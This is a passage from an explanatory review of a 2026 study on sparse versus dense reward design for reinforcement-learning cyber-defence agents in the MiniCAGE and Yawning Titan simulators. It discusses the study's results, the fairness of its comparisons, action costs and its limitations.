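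In the worst 5% of results, the sparse positive agents had an average of 3.11 hosts compromised, against 2.02. The abstract describes the policies learned from suitable sparse rewards as lower-risk, which was true in most of the simpler tests described below but not, by this measure, in MiniCAGE. The researchers acknowledge the higher figure in an appendix and suggest that better training settings might lower it. They also suggest that the best way to protect the operational server above all else may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck there, a strategy they call untenable for a real network.

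The sparse negative reward penalised only Impact, the event that matters most, yet agents trained with it had by far the most Impacts. As an agent improves, Impacts become rare, so it rarely receives the only feedback from which it could improve further. Adding the same penalty to the sparse positive reward raised Impacts from 0.28 to 2.56 per game.

### How fair was the comparison?

Agents trained on each main reward did best on the measure closest to that reward. Those trained to keep the number of compromised hosts at zero had the fewest compromised hosts, and those trained on the official penalties had the best average official score. The ground truth score usefully corrects for intrusions that vanish within a step, but it also reflects a value judgement, because it gives equal weight to a laptop and the operational server and leaves out both Impact and the disruption from Restores. A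 score that weighted hosts by importance could favour either group of agents, depending on the weights for enterprise hosts and the operational server.

The standard agents were also a weak baseline. They lost about 99 points per game against B-line, about 86 of them from restores, while the retrained Cardiff agents lost 16 over the same number of steps. The simulators differ slightly, and the Cardiff agents had advantages unrelated to rewards, such as extra inputs and longer training (75,000 games, against the equivalent of 25,000). The researchers used default training settings and didn't search for better ones. Their results show that sparse positive rewards can beat the standard penalties on some measures under those settings, but the Cardiff agents had already defended far better with the same penalties.

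Another limitation is that the agents were tested only against B-line. The sparse positive agents let it take user machines about 20 times per game and kept winning them back. Meander attacks every user machine before it moves on, so this approach might have failed against it or worked very well. The choice of attacker can matter a lot. In the 2023 experiments, two of the altered sets of penalties looked harmless until the agents faced Meander.

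The evidence on reliable training is also mixed. Individual training runs were steadier over time with the sparse positive reward than with the standard penalties, but the final results varied more from run to run. When the researchers repeated the comparison with DQN, a training method that estimates the value of each action, the ranking by compromised hosts was the same (1.48 against 1.57), and the sparse positive agents again had the higher worst-case figure.

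### Results in Yawning Titan

The evidence for sparse rewards is much stronger in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator where the researchers ran most of their tests. They arranged 2 to 50 hosts in a single line. The attacker enters at a fixed host, attacks in 90% of steps and always succeeds unless a decoy stops it. The defender can scan the network, restore a host or, in the extended version, place a decoy. Besides the sparse rewards, the researchers tested a dense penalty of 1 point per compromised host and a "complex dense" version that also subtracts 0.5 for a Restore and 0.25 for a decoy.

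The experiments also varied who moves first. When the order is random, the attacker can sometimes act twice before the defender responds. The table shows the average number of compromised hosts across all network sizes, with decoys available.

| Who moves first | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Dense | Complex dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.13 | 5.65 |
| Defender | 0.27 | 0.61 | 2.98 | 3.99 |
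| Random | 6.91 | 4.50 | 11.75 | 13.24 |

When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the defender can't undo an attack before it counts toward the score. On the 50-host network, all 25 runs with the sparse positive reward reached 0.90, and none of the runs with dense rewards did.

The result reverses in one setting, where the defender moves first, has no decoys, and protects a network of 10 or more hosts. Because the attacker moves last in each step, the network is clean at the end of a step only when the attacker happens to be idle, so the sparse positive agent can earn its reward in at most about one step in ten. The simple dense penalty works better here, with 1.76 compromised hosts against 3.91 for the sparse positive reward on 10 hosts, and 8.30 against 12.68 on 50. The researchers therefore recommend sparse rewards only if the agent can encounter them often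 during training.

They also checked whether the benefit came just from using positive numbers. Subtracting 1 from every sparse positive reward, so that the agent receives 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, gave similar results on 10 hosts. Turning the dense penalty into a reward for every clean host also made little difference, so the sign of the reward wasn't the main cause of the benefit.

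When the researchers added different constants to the reward, performance at first changed sharply, although adding a constant doesn't alter the best policy. The PPO software they used limits the combined size of each update to the policy and to the part of the agent that predicts future reward. Large prediction errors used up most of that limit, leaving little room for the policy to improve. After the researchers separated the two parts and tuned the settings further, most of the constants worked about equally well.

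The same fault could also have worsened the results for the dense rewards. A state that gives a reward of r at every step has a value of about r / (1 − γ). With the researchers' γ of 0.92 for this test, the largest shift gave a fully compromised network a value of −18.75. Under the dense penalty, a fully compromised network of 10 hosts would have a value of −125. Rewarding clean hosts instead doesn't rule out this explanation, because those rewards are just as large. Dividing the dense penalty by the number of hosts would be a better test. Sparse positive rewards still did better on average when the researchers switched to DQN (1.48 compromised hosts against 3.80 for the simple dense penalty), but DQN may also be sensitive to large rewards.

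The plain-language summary of *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* goes further and describes the advantage as growing with the size and realism of the environment. The results mostly support the claim about size in absolute terms, but not the claim about realism, since the advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two simulators.

### Do sparse rewards save costly actions?

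According to the 2026 work, sparse rewards can lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly, even when the reward doesn't penalize those actions. In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive agents used 66 Restores per game, compared with 86 for the standard agents. They were still resetting a machine, nearly always a user machine, in two steps out of three. Judging by their score, the retrained Cardiff agents used at most about 16 Restores per game against B-line.

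In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive reward did not penalize restoring hosts or placing decoys. Agents trained with it restored a host in all 100 steps when the attacker moved first, and placed a decoy in 99 of the 100 when the defender moved first. The table compares them with agents that were penalized for these actions, and the last two columns apply the complex dense reward's action penalties to both groups.

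| Who moves first | Sparse positive: Restores / decoys | Complex dense: Restores / decoys | Cost of sparse positive actions | Cost of complex dense actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 100 / 0 | 81.3 / 18.7 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
| Defender | 0.6 / 99.4 | 41.1 / 58.0 | 25.2 | 35.0 |
| Random | 59.1 / 40.9 | 80.7 / 17.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

In two of the three turn orders, the agents without action penalties would have incurred smaller total penalties, even though they acted in practically every step. When the defender moved first, they had learned to prevent attacks with decoys, which carry a smaller penalty than Restores. When the attacker moved first, about 90 of the 100 Restores were necessary because the attacker had just taken a host. The other 10 or so came in steps when the attacker had done nothing, and an agent with no penalty on Restore had no reason to avoid them.

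Effective defence can therefore reduce the need for repairs, which may be what the researchers observed in MiniCAGE. This is different from an agent holding back on repairs that are needed. If a real network's owner cared about interrupted users, the sparse positive reward would give the agent no information about that.

### Limits and recommendations

The researchers recommend rewards that match the defender's goal and that the agent can encounter frequently. They don't claim that sparse rewards are always better, but they expect them to work well in network defence, partly because every game begins with a clean or nearly clean network, so a new agent earns its first points before it has learned anything. A defender deployed after an attacker had already spread would not get those early points.

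They list other limits of their study. Real attackers don't take turns and can change their behaviour, and the researchers tested only two training methods and a few dense rewards. One kind of dense reward they left out adds guidance without changing the best policy. It assigns each state s a "potential" Φ(s), a rough measure of how good the state is, and pays the agent for the change between one step and the next:

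γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. A defender could earn points for pushing the attacker further from the operational server and lose them again when it returned. Designing such a reward for an agent that can't see the true state of the network is an open problem, according to the researchers.

The ground truth score has a similar restriction. Calculating it requires knowing exactly which hosts the attacker holds at every moment, and in a working network neither the defender nor its operators would have that information. The researchers therefore recommend it for designing rewards and evaluating agents in a simulator.
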